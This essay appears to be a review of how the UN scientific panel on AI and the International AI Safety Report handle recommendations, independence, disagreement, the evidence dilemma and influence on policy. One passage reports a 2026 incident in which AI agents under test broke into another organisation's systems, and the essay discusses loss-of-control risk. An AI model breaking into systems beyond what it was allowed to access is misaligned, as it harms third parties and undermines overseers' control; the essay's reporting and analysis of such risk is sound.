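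Bengio and colleagues pass this test in their executive summary. After mentioning the uses of AI in healthcare, research and education, they write that "to realise their full potential, risks must be effectively managed". After stating this aim, they give the factual reason that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. But the passage meets the test partly because it is so general. A government that wants to license AI models and one that wants only voluntary standards could both accept it, since "effectively" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

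The UN panel fails the test in a passage about the global South. It observes that AI systems reflect only a limited range of the world's languages and cultures, then adds, "Proactive investment is needed." It does not state the aim of the investment, who should pay or what they should give up. A finance minister choosing between recording a minority language and opening a rural clinic could accept the observation and still reject the conclusion.

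On the next page, the panel makes nearly the same point without breaking the rule, writing that inclusion "requires targeted investment" in data sets and benchmarks. Ministers learn what inclusion would take and can decide for themselves how much they want it. The earlier lapse is minor, and few governments would object to it. If the panel had called for limits on downloadable models in an equally bare sentence, it would probably have started a dispute.

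The rule has less effect on what people say about the reports. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief's web page presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options "rather than issuing recommendations".

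The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), nevertheless quotes panel member Qinghua Lu as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a story by the UN's own news service that appears in Global Issues, reported that the panel had called for safeguards to be adapted. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* went further, reporting that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology. An official who read only the news would reasonably think that the panel had made recommendations.

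### A panel without a rulebook

Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN panel has to balance scientific credibility against political legitimacy, and that its legitimacy depends largely on whether governments think the panel responds to their priorities and circumstances. This is close to the trade-off between credibility and relevance that Cash and colleagues described.

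The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, manage this tension with detailed procedures. In each, a plenary of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting, review and approval. The UN panel on AI has no plenary. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that it wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree, the countries adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to both write and administer the rules.

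The United Nations' scientific panel on AI had little time to prepare its preliminary report, which it released 17 weeks after first meeting on 3 March 2026. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years. At that first meeting, António Guterres told the panel's members to establish their working methods, set priorities and deliver an assessment within a few months (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

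Oweke also sees an advantage in this freedom, because the panel can choose its own methods and report formats. Speed is valuable too, since an AI assessment that took six years would describe models no longer in use. But the panel's thematic briefs, its fastest products, receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

Better procedures would answer some critics of the United Nations' AI panel but not others. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian member's links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, could create a conflict of interest. Strict rules on when members must withdraw from discussions might partly resolve that concern.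 Britain voted in favour but urged members to publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements.

The United States voted against the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Because this is an objection to the panel's existence, no drafting procedure could resolve it. American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models that the panel's report counts for 2025, so the government with the most direct authority over the leading developers is also the panel's most prominent opponent.

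### The dispute over independence

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published a week after the report, that outsiders cannot check the panel's independence from either companies or governments. They do not accuse the panel of having been captured by anyone.

The panel lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money originally came from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel does not publish the amounts, any conditions attached, or its members' individual declarations of interests. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

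The UN had already answered part of this in its FAQ, which says that panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. This addresses whether governments or UN officials may edit the findings, but it does not satisfy the demand for proof, because the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosed interests.

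Outsiders might want more separation between the panel and the UN because of passages like one in the report, which suggests that financing such as "the Global Fund on AI proposed by the UN Secretary-General" may help poorer countries. The Secretary-General recommended the panel's members, and a UN office with its own policy mandate coordinates the panel's secretariat. Readers can't tell whether the panel mentions the fund because its members think it is a good idea or because of these ties.

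Tucker and colleagues also think the panel hides disagreement. Its mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, but the report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 25 or 39 members support a particular claim.

This makes the report harder to use. The panel warns, for example, that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A minister who considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability exceeds 10 per cent, but "may" could mean 1 per cent or 60. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to use standard terms for its confidence in each claim and to present competing views where members disagree. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* moves in this direction by drawing on work by the OECD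 and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios and forecasts.

Another criticism, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, even though it warns that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models. This is partly unavoidable, because developers control access to the most advanced models. The panel's chart of test scores comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation rather than a developer. The panel could still state who produced each important result, which would take little effort and let readers discount the results they trust less.

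Tucker and colleagues argue, less persuasively, that the report covers existing harms and inequalities in less depth than advanced AI and catastrophic risk. The panel summarises its evidence under eight headings, five of which concern unequal access, local conditions, the information people share, or human rights. However, headings are a crude measure of attention, and the panel could still explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

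### Social causes of harm

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a different criticism of priorities. It responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, published the week before. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators as well as its software.

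Suppose a hospital introduces a chatbot that answers 99 per cent of patients' questions correctly, then dismisses the nurses who used to check the answers. A patient follows a wrong answer and is harmed. Someone taking a technical view would call this a malfunction and recommend a more accurate model. Someone using Dobbe's approach would also examine the decision to remove the nurses, the budget pressure behind it and the lack of a rule against it.

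Dobbe argues that the report concentrates on technical ways to reduce risk and does not explain its choice of which risks to include. It endorses system safety only in the body, not in the executive summary, which is all that many officials read. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. This follows if safety can be judged only for a particular use in a particular place, since a general-purpose model has no particular use.

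The second edition partly addresses Dobbe's criticism. It has sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient, and it lists him among its informal reviewers. But Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and refer readers to the UN panel for broader concerns.

The UN panel's report contains evidence of the kind Dobbe wants. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because an existing care network made sure patients received treatment. The panel also contrasts the United States, where employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, with Denmark, where the effects were near zero. It concludes that the same technology can have different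 results under different institutions. The American figure covers only people aged 22 to 25, so differences between the studies may explain some of the contrast.

### A conference as the source of consensus

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani (2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesizing it and forming a consensus about what it shows. He proposes that NeurIPS, a research conference, lead the last of these. He considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best synthesis available, but more than a hundred people already spend many months on it, and he thinks that asking them to build a consensus as well would be too much.

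NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, drew more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Bommasani thinks its reputation would make a consensus credible and its broad attendance would make the process legitimate. He rejects government summits as an alternative because their priorities change with elections. At the 2023 summit the American vice president, Kamala Harris, promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". At the 2025 summit her successor, J.D. Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety.

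Companies help fund NeurIPS, send many of its participants and are represented in its leadership. Bommasani acknowledges this conflict of interest but believes the conference could manage it much as it does in paper reviews. That comparison is optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can hand one paper to somebody else, while a question such as whether to restrict advanced models affects every large AI company at once. Dobbe's criticism would apply more strongly to NeurIPS, because most of its participants are technical researchers and few are nurses, labour lawyers or regulators.

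The UN panel formed after Bommasani wrote the paper and fills part of the gap he described. But his distinction is still useful. If Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel smooths over disagreement, it has published a consensus without showing the process that produced it.

### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of regulating AI before its effects are clear. Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN panel adds that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it.

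AI makes this worse because evidence about it goes out of date quickly. The panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the task length given in an annual report will be too low by a factor of 3.3 to 8 when the next one appears.

Whether to wait depends largely on how much harm would occur in the meantime. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a type of AI model is dangerous. Restricting a harmless model would do 1 unit of harm, and never restricting a dangerous one would do 9. A year of research would settle the question.

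- Restricting the model now has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
- Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 × s = 1.8s, where s is the share of the harm that would occur during the year.

Waiting is better if s, the share of the harm that would come in the first year, is below 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44 per cent. If s is 10 per cent, waiting leads to a loss of 0.18. If s is 70 per cent, the loss is 1.26, and the government should restrict the model now.

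The government could also restrict the model for a year and lift the restriction if the research shows that the model is safe. If a tenth of the loss from a needless restriction falls in that year, the expected loss is 0.08, lower than for waiting in either case. The calculation assumes that the restriction works and that the government would lift it, and the warning about entrenched measures is a reason to doubt both.

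Developers have made a similar choice. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards instead of waiting for proof of the danger.

In their NeurIPS paper, Bommasani and colleagues argue for AI policy based on rigorous evidence and scientific consensus. They define rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods. They accept that evidence and consensus often come slowly, but would rather pursue them aggressively than have governments make policy without scientists. In the example, faster research reduces s, which makes waiting safer.

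Stephen Casper and colleagues warn that demands for evidence can delay regulation. According to the UN panel, government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. A company that would lose from regulation may therefore hold the evidence that regulators are waiting for, so such delays could easily happen.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Bommasani cites Casper and colleagues on the AI industry's interest in shaping policy. A law that makes companies report incidents or give testers access to their models would produce evidence without first requiring proof of harm. They disagree mainly over stronger measures, such as blocking a release, where the answer depends on what happens by default while the research continues. Companies gain from slow research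 if they may release models until somebody proves them dangerous, but they have a reason to speed it up if they must first show that a model is acceptably safe.

### Use in laws, summits and UN debates

Both bodies have official audiences, but a report can reach its audience without affecting any decision. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI wrote forewords to the second *International AI Safety Report*, and its press release said it would inform discussions at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. These were statements of intent made before the summit. The first edition was available to the governments that met in Paris in February 2025, but Vance declined to discuss its subject, AI safety, at that meeting.

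The UN panel has a more formal route to policymakers. The resolution requires it to present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting, and the panel released its preliminary report five days before the first full session in Geneva. In the panel's press release, Guterres urged leaders to use the evidence to act together "and without delay" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). He clearly endorsed the report, but he had wanted international action on AI long before the panel existed, so his use of the evidence may be symbolic.

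The September brief shows how hard it is to trace influence. The panel published it on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, and Guterres issued a statement of support the same day. That day, 22 countries also adopted a declaration led by Finland and Norway that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The declaration addresses the same danger as the brief, but governments normally agree on such a text before they meet. The brief therefore probably came too late to shape it, unless the governments had seen a draft.

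By November, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed the declaration, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The brief may have helped persuade some of the later signatories, and so may news coverage of the incident.

Political attention to AI has grown. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. The panel's members had been in place for only seven months by then, so its work can explain little of that rise.

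On 23 November Guterres called for talks on an international framework for managing AI risks at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. The organisers expected members of the panel to attend. But dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* does not mention the panel, and reports that he supported his call with developers' own warnings, recent cyberattacks and technological outages. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, said before the summit that the world was in a good position analytically and that action now had to catch up.

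These events are good evidence that UN leaders noticed and promoted the panel's work, but weak evidence that it changed a decision. Stronger evidence would be a law or negotiating text that cited and adopted one of the panel's findings, or an official's account of how a finding changed a draft.

Diplomats could produce such evidence in 2027. The co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue have to consult governments and seek common ground on priorities for governing AI before a planned review of the UN's digital agreements. Researchers could compare the resulting text with the panel's first comprehensive report. At the review, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues.
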